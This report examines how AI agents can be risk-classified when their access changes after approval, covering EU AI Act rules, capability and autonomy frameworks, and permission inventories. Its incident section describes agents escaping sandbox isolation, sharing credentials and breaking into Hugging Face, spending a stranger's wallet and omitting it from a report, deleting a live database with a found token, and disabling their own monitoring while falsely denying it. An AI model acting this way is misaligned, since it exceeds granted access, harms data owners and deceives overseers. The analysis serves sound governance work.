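An agent's behaviour can change even if nobody updates it or gives it a new tool. The provider may have anticipated some changes, such as trying a second database when the first is offline. Some systems also keep learning from user feedback, which alters the model, and Article 43(4) covers this if the provider set the limits beforehand. Behaviour can also drift in ways nobody planned. For instance, a recruitment agent that keeps notes between tasks might gradually start to favour applicants from a few well-known employers.

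Nannini and colleagues write that distinguishing anticipated adaptation from substantial modification is a particular compliance problem for agents. They conclude that high-risk agents with "untraceable behavioral drift" cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements.

This conclusion is reasonable because a provider has to show that its system is accurate and that people can oversee it. If the provider can't tell how the agent's behaviour has changed since the assessment, it doesn't know whether the original test results still describe the agent. Even if the change is harmless, the provider can't demonstrate that.

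However, the conclusion doesn't apply to every agent. An agent that starts every task with the same model and tools and no memory will vary from run to run, but it won't drift over time. If an agent does drift, its provider can make the drift easier to trace by logging each tool call, keeping copies of the agent's notes and rerunning a fixed set of test applications every week. If the recruitment agent began to favour certain employers, the provider could detect this in the weekly test and delete the notes or restore an earlier copy, but it might not be able to explain exactly how the notes had that effect. The Commission has not said whether drift that a provider can detect and reverse but not fully explain counts as traceable.

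Drift might also break the Act's requirements without being a substantial modification, because Article 3(23) requires a change to the system. Edits to an agent's saved notes arguably change the system, but a shift in the kind of applications it receives does not. The provider would still have to correct any loss of accuracy caused by such a shift, even though the shift would not trigger a new conformity assessment.

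Nannini and colleagues recommend that providers begin by listing all of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. This is sensible and would record much that the Act's classification leaves out. But like the invoice agent's approval file, the list would be out of date as soon as the agent was granted a new permission mid-task.

### How broad should the first assessment be?

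A provider can avoid many of these problems by assessing more at the start. If the initial assessment covers later model versions, further data sources and a range of tools, adding them is not an unforeseen change. CERRE describes the breadth of the assessment as a strategic choice, because a broad assessment means more work for the original provider, while a narrow one leaves customers to reassess the system when they change it.

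CERRE also wants routine updates to remain outside the substantial modification rules, so that fear of a new assessment doesn't deter providers from improving their systems. Its project had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in that outcome, although CERRE attributes the paper's views to its author alone. The concern is still reasonable, because some providers would keep selling older, less accurate versions if every model update required a full assessment.

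A broad *purpose* is risky for the provider, though, because under the Commission's draft an assistant for "any business task" may count as high-risk from the start. A broad range of *tools* within a narrow purpose doesn't have that effect. For example, a provider could describe its product as ranking applicants for shop jobs and list eight connectors it has tested. But it would have to pay to test all eight, including those that most customers never switch on.

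An assessment could also be so broad that no later change would fall outside it. CERRE addresses a similar problem, in which many small updates add up to a different system. It suggests that regulators could require periodic checks on whether minor changes have together become substantial. The interval between checks would matter a great deal for an agent that gains a little access every day.

### A tool added during a task

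The invoice agent isn't high-risk, so connecting a mailbox to it would require no new conformity assessment, however much the mailbox increased its authority. A high-risk agent is a better test of Article 3(23). Suppose an employer buys one that ranks job applicants from their CVs. Halfway through a task, a recruiter connects a mailbox so that the agent can look for missing references.

The employer would first have to decide whether the recruiter changed the system. If the product came with an email connector switched off and the recruiter turned it on, the recruiter only used a setting, like the retailer who lowered the cut-off for the shortlist. Installing a connector from another company is much easier to call a change. The employer would then have to check the mailbox access against the original conformity assessment and its technical documentation.

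| What the original documents contain | Likely result |
|---|---|
| A named email connector with read-only access, and test results for it | Foreseen, so not a substantial modification if the access stays read-only |
| A general statement that customers may add connectors, with no tests | Open to dispute, because the provider expected connectors but did not assess this one |
| CVs and job descriptions as the only inputs | Unforeseen, and substantial if it affects compliance or changes the purpose |

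The agent is still ranking job applicants, so its purpose probably hasn't changed. The mailbox may still affect compliance, depending on how the agent uses it. If references now influence the ranking, the provider's accuracy and bias tests no longer cover the system as it operates. If the agent only checks that a reference has arrived, the ranking may be unaffected, but anyone who knows the address can still send the agent text meant to manipulate it.

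The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products, defines substantial modification similarly. According to CERRE, the test in the Commission's draft guidance on that law is whether an update introduces new threat vectors, enables new attacks, or changes the likelihood or impact of known risks. By that test, adding a mailbox open to outsiders would probably be a substantial modification unless the original assessment had covered it. CERRE wants guidance on the AI Act to use the same method, and it includes external tools and additional data sources among the changes that may alter a system's risk.

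If the change is substantial, the employer becomes the provider and needs a new conformity assessment. Article 3(23) sets no minimum duration, so even access that lasts only an hour could be a substantial change.

The case is harder if the agent installs the connector itself. Under Article 25(1), the duties fall on whoever makes the modification, but no person made this one. The employer let the agent install software, and the provider designed the agent with that ability. The provider could argue that it foresaw the installation of tools in general, but it would have to show that its assessment covered a tool it had never seen.

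## What do security incidents show about access gained after approval?

The invoice agent is invented, but real agents have gained access in similar ways. Seven cases from 2025 and 2026 show three patterns: the agent's access grew during the task, the agent had too much access from the start, or the agent misused access that stayed the same. Only the first pattern is direct evidence against static classification, because in the other two the reviewer could have seen the access on the day of the approval, even if the misuse was hard to predict.

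### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, OpenAI gave each agent an isolated computer with ordinary programming tools and intended the agents to work separately. They could install software packages through Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI ran on its own network so that agents would not have to contact the internet. OpenAI ran the agents without the filters that stop its public products from attempting dangerous hacking, to measure the models' full ability.

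The problems began two months earlier, in training runs. Many agents shared one credential for Artifactory, and in May they began using it to leave notes for each other. This was an unexpected use of a permission OpenAI had given them and required no new access. By 26 May, some agents had also exploited flaws in Artifactory to reach the internet, and a month later others had administrator rights over Artifactory.

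OpenAI had several chances to reconsider the arrangement before the break-in:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).
- On 27 June, a security tool flagged unusual network activity. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and noticed the message board, but the on-call team advised that the run didn't need to stop.
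- On 5 July, after the agents' traffic had knocked Artifactory offline, staff found that somebody had taken administrator-level control of it. They revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaw that had given them those rights.

OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July. The leaders handling the outage had not understood that agents were communicating, or why it mattered.

A day later, agents had internet access again. On 10 July, one of them found credentials for 14 Hugging Face users exposed on the public web and shared them with the other agents. From 11 to 13 July, the agents used stolen credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run commands on 41 of the machines that process its datasets. They collected more credentials, read some private data and downloaded four private code repositories.

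Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, gives the victim's account. The company detected the intrusion within days, using a language model to sort through its security alerts. The attacker reached a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials, and the company's logs recorded more than 17,000 of its actions. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets. It could tell that an AI agent system was responsible, but not whose system it was. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of the attacker's actions failed.

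OpenAI took longer to work out what had happened. On 17 July, it asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected. Two days later, an alert about OpenAI's internal network led to an investigation. On 20 July, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and the two companies connected the cases. This was nine days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's machines, and 55 days after agents first got past the internet restrictions.

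The Hugging Face credentials worked like the payments key in the invoice folder. The agents also shared access with each other, much as a parent agent passes it to a sub-agent, though nobody had set them up to delegate. But they got much of their access by breaking in, which is not one of the invoice agent's five routes and would not appear in any register of grants.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety research groups. The researchers found that the agents that looked for ways to cheat had usually been given impossible tasks by mistake. OpenAI's figures support this. Its models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198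 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) described the agents as looking for the test's solutions, while Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. The difference matters little for approval, because in both accounts something one agent discovered became available to hundreds of others. A reviewer who assessed each agent's access separately would have badly underestimated what they could do together.

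A one-time approval depends on somebody recognising when its assumptions have failed. This incident is arguably weak evidence about static classification, because OpenAI had already isolated the models knowing they might be dangerous, and a higher risk class might have changed nothing. But the isolation was supposed to stop agents from reaching the internet or each other, and by the end of May it had failed at both. Staff saw evidence of this, but nothing forced them to reassess the whole set-up. OpenAI fixed one flaw in Artifactory and restarted the tests. The people who saw the early signs were not the ones who decided to restart.

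Faster monitoring might have helped. OpenAI has software that scans a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but was not using it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved the software using lessons from the incident.

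### Two incidents that took months to find

OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had spent a stranger's cryptocurrency, according to *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026). On 26 June, the model was updating a trading app and needed to test it on Sepolia, a practice version of the Ethereum network. Testing required a small fee in Sepolia's own tokens, which have little real-world value. After failing to get free tokens, the model used a funded wallet without authorisation.

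In its written reasoning, the model questioned whether it had permission. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the model decided it could use the wallet because the access details were public and the funds were "effectively abandoned". It then left the payment out of its report on the task, according to *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026). OpenAI discovered the payment in September, more than two months later.

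The sum was trivial, but the same behaviour with a real wallet would be theft. This case is also harder for a reviewer than the payments key, because a company can search its own folders for stray keys before it approves an agent but can't search the whole web. An agent that can browse the web may be able to use any working credential that someone has left there.

Also in June, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not know for months. The Australian government learned of it only in September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the direct effects were minor but called the incident unacceptable.

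In both cases, an approval that relied on the agent's owner to report changes would have failed, because the owner didn't know about them. The agent's reasoning recorded the wallet payment, but the agent left it out of the report. An agent's own summary is therefore a poor way to find out whether its access has grown.

### A stray token and a changed tool

Ordinary companies have had similar problems with commercial products. In April 2026, Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, said a coding agent had deleted his company's live database. The agent, running in the code editor Cursor on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a test copy of the system when it hit a problem with a credential.

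The agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It found an access token in a file unrelated to its task and used it. The volume held live customer data, and deleting it also removed the backups kept with it. The deletion took seconds. Railway later recovered the data.

Crane's team had created the token to manage web domains and hadn't realised that it could also delete data. The agent therefore used a credential that nobody had given it for the task and that carried far more authority than its owner intended. A review of the agent's settings would not have revealed either problem, although a search of the files it could read might have found the token.

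The other commercial case involves a tool that changed after approval. In 2025, Check Point Research, part of a security company, found a flaw in how Cursor handled tools connected through the Model Context Protocol. Cursor asked the user to approve a tool's configuration once. If somebody later changed the command in that configuration, Cursor ran the new command without asking again. In a shared project, a colleague or an intruder could add a harmless tool, wait for others to approve it and then replace it with a malicious one.

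The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-54136 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Check Point reported it to Cursor on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released a fix on 29 July. Since then, Cursor has asked for approval again whenever the configuration changes. Check Point demonstrated the attack but did not report any real victims.

This is a small-scale version of static classification, because Cursor kept applying one user decision to something the user had never seen. It is also the closest real match for the invoice agent's text-extraction supplier, since the tool's name stayed the same while its behaviour changed. But the fix would not help if the supplier changed the tool on its own servers.

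### Harm without new access

Some agents do damage with access they already have. In July 2026, several developers reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had deleted files and whole databases without their consent, according to the OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an AI-generated summary of news coverage. OpenAI had warned of such risks beforehand.

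Nothing in the summary suggests that the model acquired new credentials. More likely, the developers ran it with their own permissions, which included the right to delete. Few coding tasks require the power to erase a working database, so the model's access seems to have been too broad from the start. A reviewer applying least privilege could have removed that power before the model ran.

Two incidents from October 2026 are closer to pure misuse. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that agents at OpenAI took routine instructions as permission to weaken the systems monitoring them. In one incident, on 3 October, an agent doing a repair turned off automatic alerts to the security team. It applied to the alerts an earlier instruction not to send messages while searching the company's chat history.

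In the other incident, which OpenAI discovered on 6 October, an agent was moving a program to a new set-up. It removed the program's connection to the monitoring system to make the result match an example it had been given. It then falsely told the user that it hadn't removed the connection. OpenAI suggested that the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

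Neither agent appears to have needed new access, because changing code and settings was part of its job. The immediate cause was how the agents interpreted their instructions. Their access was also arguably too broad, since an agent rarely needs to be able to switch off its own monitor.

In both cases, the agent's permissions stayed the same, but the agent weakened a safeguard that a reviewer might have relied on when approving them. A complete approval file would therefore have to list such safeguards along with the agent's tools and credentials.

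### How many cases count against static classification?

Counting the October incidents as one case gives seven in total.

| Case | Access intended | Access gained, and how | Effect | Time to detection | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Isolated computer and software packages | Internet, credentials and servers, through found credentials, sharing between agents and break-ins | Private data and code taken | Days for Hugging Face; nine days for OpenAI to make the link | Grew |
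| Test wallet, June 2026 | Tools for updating and testing an app | A stranger's wallet, through found access details | Tokens of little value spent | Over two months | Grew |
| Medicare portal, June 2026 | No right to enter the portal | Unauthorised access, through a break-in | Minor direct effects, according to the prime minister | Months | Grew |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | A test copy of the system | Control of live storage, through a found token | Live database deleted, later recovered | Short, because live data disappeared | Grew |
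| Cursor flaw, 2025 | A tool the user had approved | Whatever the replaced command could do, through a changed tool | No reported victims | Fixed 13 days after Check Point's report | Grew |
| GPT-5.6 deletions, July 2026 | Probably the developer's own permissions | None reported | Files and databases lost | Not reported | Too broad |
| Weakened monitoring, October 2026 | Permission to change code and settings | None reported | Alerts and a monitor disabled | Not reported; OpenAI published both by 20 October | Misused |

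Five of the seven cases fall under growth in access, one under excessive access and one under misuse. The classification of PocketOS is the most debatable. If the agent could read the file with the token from the start, it already had the authority to delete the database, and the reviewer overlooked that authority. On that stricter reading, PocketOS is a case of excessive access, which leaves four cases of growth, two of excessive access and one of misuse.

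Agents most often gained access through credentials they found, as in three of the five growth cases. Other reports describe the same behaviour. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol, in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, reused an access token that another laboratory's agent had left in public. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reports that another OpenAI model used exposed credentials without authorisation while looking for earnings figures in a Californian county.

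None of the seven incidents arose from a user deliberately connecting a mailbox or from a new machine coming with a powerful default identity. Those routes may still be unsafe. Connecting a mailbox is legitimate, so nobody files an incident report about it unless harm follows. Even then, the report will probably describe a leaked email and may not mention when or how the agent got access to the mailbox. Incident reports therefore probably overstate the share of dramatic break-ins and understate the share of ordinary grants of access.

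### How far can these incidents be trusted as evidence?

The seven cases were picked to cover different kinds of access, so the share in which access grew can't be used to estimate how often that happens. There are also good reasons to doubt that the cases represent normal commercial use.

Some incidents come from laboratory testing. OpenAI ran the Hugging Face agents with reduced safeguards and let them work for much longer than its products allow. When the company later repeated the test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and the software around the model, it found that the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. A business using the commercial product should expect far fewer attacks of this kind.

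But testing conditions can also influence the models that companies later sell. In another June incident, an OpenAI model got past the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data. Forlini reports that the automated grader marked some of the model's responses correct and others incorrect. If a grader rewards answers that a model obtained by breaking in, training can make break-ins more likely. The PocketOS and October cases also show that agents can overstep during routine software work, without anyone asking them to attack anything.

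Disclosure is selective as well. OpenAI models were involved in five of the seven cases, but this may reflect OpenAI's reporting more than its models. By mid-October the company had published 19 incidents under a voluntary framework that lets it decide what to reveal. It committed to the framework after outsiders reported that its agents had taken over a German wiki as a message board. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI's statement about the wiki did not say what the company had known or when. OpenAI replied, correctly, that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents. A company that publishes nothing will look safer than one that publishes 19 cases.

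Other companies also choose when to disclose incidents. Xbow, which sells agents that, with clients' permission, probe their systems for weaknesses, revealed a laboratory incident about seven months after it happened. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that staff had forgotten to switch on the safety limits, and the agent stole credentials and used them to explore the target's Slack workspace.

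The independent review of the Hugging Face attack had limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. They mostly studied the week from 7 to 13 July, and their remit excluded the earlier training incidents and OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they wrote that nothing important to their conclusions was missing apart from the redactions they marked. The evidence about what the agents did that week is therefore strong. The public has only OpenAI's account of the missed warnings in May and June, which matter more to the question of reopening an approval.

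The biggest gap in the evidence is that nobody publishes how many tasks agents perform, how many of those involve new access, or how often new access leads to harm. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against a user's intention, but without the total number of tasks, readers can't tell whether that is an alarming rate or a negligible one. The list also leaves out accidents and cases where the user willingly gave the agent more access than was wise.

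Unlike incident reports, tests can measure how often agents try to exceed their limits. Axios reports that the AI Security Institute found that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of its cybersecurity test runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. Cheating meant taking an action that was prohibited or outside the task's scope. These rates suggest that the problem affects more than one company's models, but they describe attempts on difficult hacking tests, where an agent has more reason to look for a way around its limits than it would when drafting ledger entries.

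*AI agents: The new attack surface* (2025) does not establish whether agents gained access after approval. In its survey of 353 IT professionals, 80% said that their companies' agents had taken unintended actions, and 39% mentioned access to unauthorised systems, but the agents may have been able to reach those systems from their first day. The survey also measured what respondents remembered or believed. Dimensional Research conducted it, and SailPoint, which sells software for managing identities and permissions, paid for it. SailPoint benefits if buyers worry about unauthorised access.

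Better incident reports would help more than another survey. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers and deployers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about an agent's tools, and give them to investigators on request. To judge whether an approval had gone out of date, investigators would also need the agent's permissions at the start of the task and the time of each later change. In the case of the GPT-5.6 deletions, these records could help them check whether the developers had given the model permission to delete their databases or it had gained access another way.

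## What does classifying by capability tell a buyer?

An agent's permissions can change within a minute, so a buyer may prefer to classify it by something steadier, such as what it can do. Capability-based classification takes two forms. AI developers and EU law grade the model that chooses the agent's steps. Cloud providers and researchers have proposed grading the whole agent by its autonomy, meaning how much it does without a person.

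### Grading the model

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish a safety framework built around capability thresholds. A threshold describes an ability that could lead to severe harm, and the developer plans stronger safeguards for models that reach it. Together, the frameworks cover chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, AI research done by AI, and models that might undermine human control. They don't measure ordinary business losses, such as losses from fraudulent payments.

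The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines a High model as one that could make existing routes to severe harm worse, and a Critical model as one that could open up new routes. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it deploys a model at either level, and also while it develops a Critical model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis, points out that the framework does not detail the capability tests, so a buyer cannot learn from the framework how OpenAI decides that a model has reached a given level.

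Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at the Critical level. On 7 August, after a few days of internal tests, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity. By 1 September it had gathered more evidence and decided that Astra met the threshold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, this means that "with the right tools and access" the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that Astra's results also led OpenAI to start rewriting the framework.

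Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) explains more about its testing. It relies on "early warning evaluations", which estimate how close a model is to a threshold. Testers give the model supporting software and extra computing time to approximate the systems that people will probably build with it. Google may skip the full assessment for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. An outside commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the latest update but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

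Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a table of "capability or usage" thresholds. Most describe what a model can do, such as significantly helping someone with basic technical training to make a chemical or biological weapon. But one applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have "extensive access to sensitive assets", along with some capacity for independent action and subterfuge. Whether a model crosses that threshold depends partly on where its owner uses it.

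The EU's AI Act has a category called "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" for models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. General-purpose models can do many kinds of task, and other companies build them into their products. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The provider calculates this total and must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold. The total counts only training, so it doesn't change when someone connects a mailbox to an agent built on the model.

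The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, using criteria in Annex XIII. These include the model's size, its number of business users and, under point (e), its benchmark results, level of autonomy and access to tools. The Commission says autonomy or tool use can be decisive, so a supplier might bring a model into the category by offering it with powerful tools. But the Commission would not review a model because one customer's agent gained a payments key.

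The provider of a designated model has duties that include managing the risks of the model's use in agents. A buyer can check whether a model is in the category, because the Act requires the Commission to publish a list. The list won't help a buyer compare two agents that run on the same model.

### Grading the agent's autonomy

AWS's *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, which Amazon's cloud business published in November 2025, sorts agents into four scopes. AWS illustrates them with an agent that arranges meetings:

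- **Scope 1, no agency:** The agent finds times when everyone is free, and a person books the meeting.
- **Scope 2, prescribed agency:** The agent suggests a time and sends the invitation once a person approves it.
- **Scope 3, supervised agency:** A person asks for a meeting, and the agent books it without further approval.
- **Scope 4, full agency:** The agent reads a summary of an earlier meeting, notices that people agreed to meet again, and books a time without anyone asking.

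AWS recommends stricter controls for each higher scope. It tells organisations to assess their own agents and to use the matrix in procurement. The invoice agent is hard to place because it creates drafts in the ledger without asking, which suggests Scope 3, but an accountant approves each entry before it counts, which suggests Scope 2.

AWS defines agency as the range of actions an agent may take and autonomy as how freely it acts without a person. It accepts that an agent can have a lot of one and little of the other, but the matrix raises both together, from none to limited, high and full. In *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, published on the website of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, Huang (2025) argues that a single scale confuses read and write access with autonomy. An agent that can only read may still search a company's records all day without supervision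 and leak what it finds. Another may be able to change records but need approval for each change. The two pose different risks, and neither fits well on AWS's scale. "No agency" is also a misleading name for Scope 1, because a read-only agent can decide what to search for and which results to combine.

Huang is right about this, and AWS's own definitions support him. His alternative is a grid that numbers three kinds of access (read-only, write-only, and both) and three levels of autonomy from 1 to 3, then multiplies the two numbers to get a risk score. But he describes a fraud-detection agent that continuously reads payment records as lower risk than an agent that needs approval for every change, even though the first scores 3 (1 × 3) and the second scores 2 (2 × 1). The invoice agent's score also wouldn't change when it gets the payments key, because it can already read and write. A buyer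 needs to know the agent's permissions, meaning what it can read or change.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, separate autonomy from the agent's tools. They define it as how far a developer designs an agent to work without its user, and they name five levels after the user's role:

1. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help.
2. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent.
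3. A consultant gives advice and preferences to an agent that leads.
4. An approver deals with obstacles and signs off on important actions.
5. An observer can only watch or switch the agent off.

On this view, autonomy is a design choice. A developer can make a very capable model ask before every action. An agent whose only tool is a calculator can run all day without supervision, so it has high autonomy even though it can do very little.

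The researchers suggest measuring an agent's level with an "assisted evaluation". A tester sets a pass mark and lets the agent attempt some tasks alone. If it passes, it is at Level 5. If it fails, a standby user helps a little more in each round until it passes, and the least help it needed determines its level. But an agent may need help either because its developer made it ask for approval or because it isn't good enough at the task, and it would get a low level in both cases. A better model could raise the level of an agent that wasn't good enough, even if the developer hadn't changed the design.

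Feng and colleagues also propose that an independent body issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate with a particular model, set of tools and working environment. They expect that a new tool could invalidate the certificate. For example, an agent that gains the power to alter a database may face decisions that need approval but never came up in testing. The developer would then have to apply again, although the certifier could speed up the review of a minor change. If the invoice agent had such a certificate, connecting a mailbox might invalidate it in the middle of a task.

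Buyers also need to know which scale a supplier is using, because the same level number can mean different things. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several scales. At Level 2 of Morris and colleagues' scale, the AI is a consultant that acts only when a person calls on it, whereas a Level 2 agent on Feng and colleagues' scale can work through a complex task by itself while the user does something else. A contract that promises "Level 2 autonomy" is therefore ambiguous unless it names the scale. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for agents that organisations build themselves, uses Feng and colleagues' levels.

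| Scheme | Test | Who decides | When repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Tests of capability and behaviour, with a review of safeguards | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy | Every 3 to 6 months, and when a significantly more capable model is released |
| OpenAI's framework | Internal tests and expert assessments | Management, on the advice of an internal safety group | For new frontier models, and possibly when new data emerges |
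| Google DeepMind's framework | Early warning evaluations | Internal governance bodies | Before a new model's first external release, then after a material rise in capability |
| AI Act, systemic risk | Training compute or the Annex XIII criteria | The provider notifies; the Commission can designate | At the provider's request, from six months after designation |
| AWS's matrix | Comparison with four descriptions | The organisation using the agent | No fixed interval |
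| Feng and colleagues' proposal | Assisted evaluation | An independent certifier | When the agent's specifications or environment change |

### Does a capability class survive new access?

The best argument for classifying agents by capability has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, rarely change during a task.
2. Capability limits what an agent can do with any access it gains.
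3. A class based on capability therefore stays valid when permissions change.

A model's weights rarely change during a task, and none of the invoice agent's five changes would alter them. But many buyers use a model over the internet, and its supplier can replace it between tasks. A sub-agent may also run on a different model from its parent. If the buyer can insist on a fixed version, its capability class may last until the supplier retires that version. In the EU, replacing the model in a high-risk system may also raise the question of whether the system needs a new conformity assessment.

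The definition of a class can change even when the model doesn't. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and the May version revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. A buyer who recorded only "below Anthropic's threshold" in an approval file would need to look up which threshold applied when the entry was made.

The second premise is harder to use because nobody can measure the limit directly. Testers learn only what a model did with the tools, instructions and time they gave it, and someone else may get it to do more. Anthropic acknowledged in October 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though it thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models. By February 2026, Anthropic found it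 increasingly difficult to rule out that a model had crossed its threshold for automated AI research, and its assessments were more subjective than it wanted.

Access granted during a task can also supply an ability that the model lacks, so it can increase what an agent can do as well as what it can reach. A model that can't read a blurred scan may be able to get the text from an extraction service. Google expects AI research to speed up more because of systems that combine several models in a workflow than because of any single model. Other agents can also supply the missing ability, as when the agents that attacked Hugging Face shared their discoveries.

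Even a perfectly measured limit would often be too high to be useful. Many current models can fill in a payment form. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database could do so because its token gave it too much access, and a much weaker model could have done the same. Conversely, an agent running on Astra may pose little risk if it can only summarise text that a user pastes into an isolated machine. Google DeepMind similarly notes that small private deployments of its own models may pose substantially less risk than large public ones.

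The class does stay the same when permissions change, because the assessment mostly left permissions out. But the buyer wanted a stable risk class, and a stable capability class doesn't help much with that. When the invoice agent finds the payments key, its model is no more capable than before, but the company is now at risk of losing money.

A buyer could justify classifying by capability by assuming that every agent will eventually gain all the access its model could use, but would still have to decide which agents built on a frontier model need closer supervision. A meeting scheduler and a payments agent built on such a model would both be in the highest class. The assumption would be cautious, and it might be practical for a weak model.

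Capability is more useful for deciding how far to trust the limits on an agent's access. A model that can find unknown security flaws may obtain access that nobody granted, as OpenAI's agents did by exploiting Artifactory. The list of approved permissions is then weaker evidence of what the agent can reach, so the buyer needs stronger barriers and closer monitoring. AWS uses its matrix similarly, basing the strictness of controls outside the agent on the agent's autonomy. A less capable model is less likely to break through those barriers, although it could still use a key that someone left in a folder.

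### How quickly does the class go out of date?

The Remote Labor Index measures how often evaluators judge an AI agent's work on real freelance projects to be at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects.

A reviewer in October 2025 could reasonably have written that AI agents almost never complete a professional project to a human standard. If a three-year authorization relied on that statement, a newer model could make it false long before the authorization expired. Anthropic reassesses its own models far more often than every three years. Its original policy called for tests every three months, and in October 2024 it extended the interval to six months so that testers would not have to rush.

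The best agent of October 2025 would still fail nearly all of these projects if a company kept it unchanged. But a supplier may upgrade the model, or a user may choose a newer one from a menu. Either change could make the agent much more capable without altering its permissions.

The same weights can also score differently depending on the tools and computing time they get in a test. The index measures how well a model does paid work, not how dangerous it is, so a low score doesn't mean the model is safe.

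If an approval depends on a model's capability, the file should record the exact model version and the tools and computing time available in the tests. If any of these changes, the buyer should check whether the test results still apply.

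## Can an agent be classified by its permissions, including those it may gain later?

Connecting a mailbox to the invoice agent changes what the agent can read and send, even though its model is no more capable than before. Permission-based classification reflects that change because it assigns a risk class by what the agent is allowed to reach. The buyer lists the agent's permissions and looks for dangerous combinations. Deciding how to treat permissions the agent may gain later is harder.

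### The permission inventory

For each resource the agent can reach, the reviewer records which operations it can perform, how sensitive the data is, and whether the agent can change anything. Microsoft recommends limiting access by resource, data and operation, and the same divisions suit an inventory. The list can get long. For example, the typical accounting agent that Nannini and colleagues describe needs connections to banking, email and document systems as well as the accounting software, because it checks invoices against purchase orders, routes them for approval and triggers payments.

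The invented invoice agent needs fewer:

| Resource | Operations | Sensitive data | Text from outsiders | Changes or outgoing data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice folder | Read files | Prices and bank details | Yes, suppliers write the invoices | None |
| Text-extraction service | Submit a file, receive text | Invoice contents | Yes, from the invoices | Files go to one approved supplier |
| Ledger | Create drafts | Draft entries | No | Drafts only, which an accountant checks |
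| Cloud batch service | Start a machine, run a batch | Copies of invoices | Yes, from the invoices | New machines, possibly with internet access |

The cloud service is the easiest row to get wrong because starting a machine seems routine, yet a machine with internet access could send the invoices anywhere. Suppose the company fixes the machines' settings in advance, with no internet access and a low-privilege identity. A reviewer might make a similar mistake with web browsing by recording it as read-only. To fetch a page, an agent must send out the page's address, and it can put confidential data in that address.

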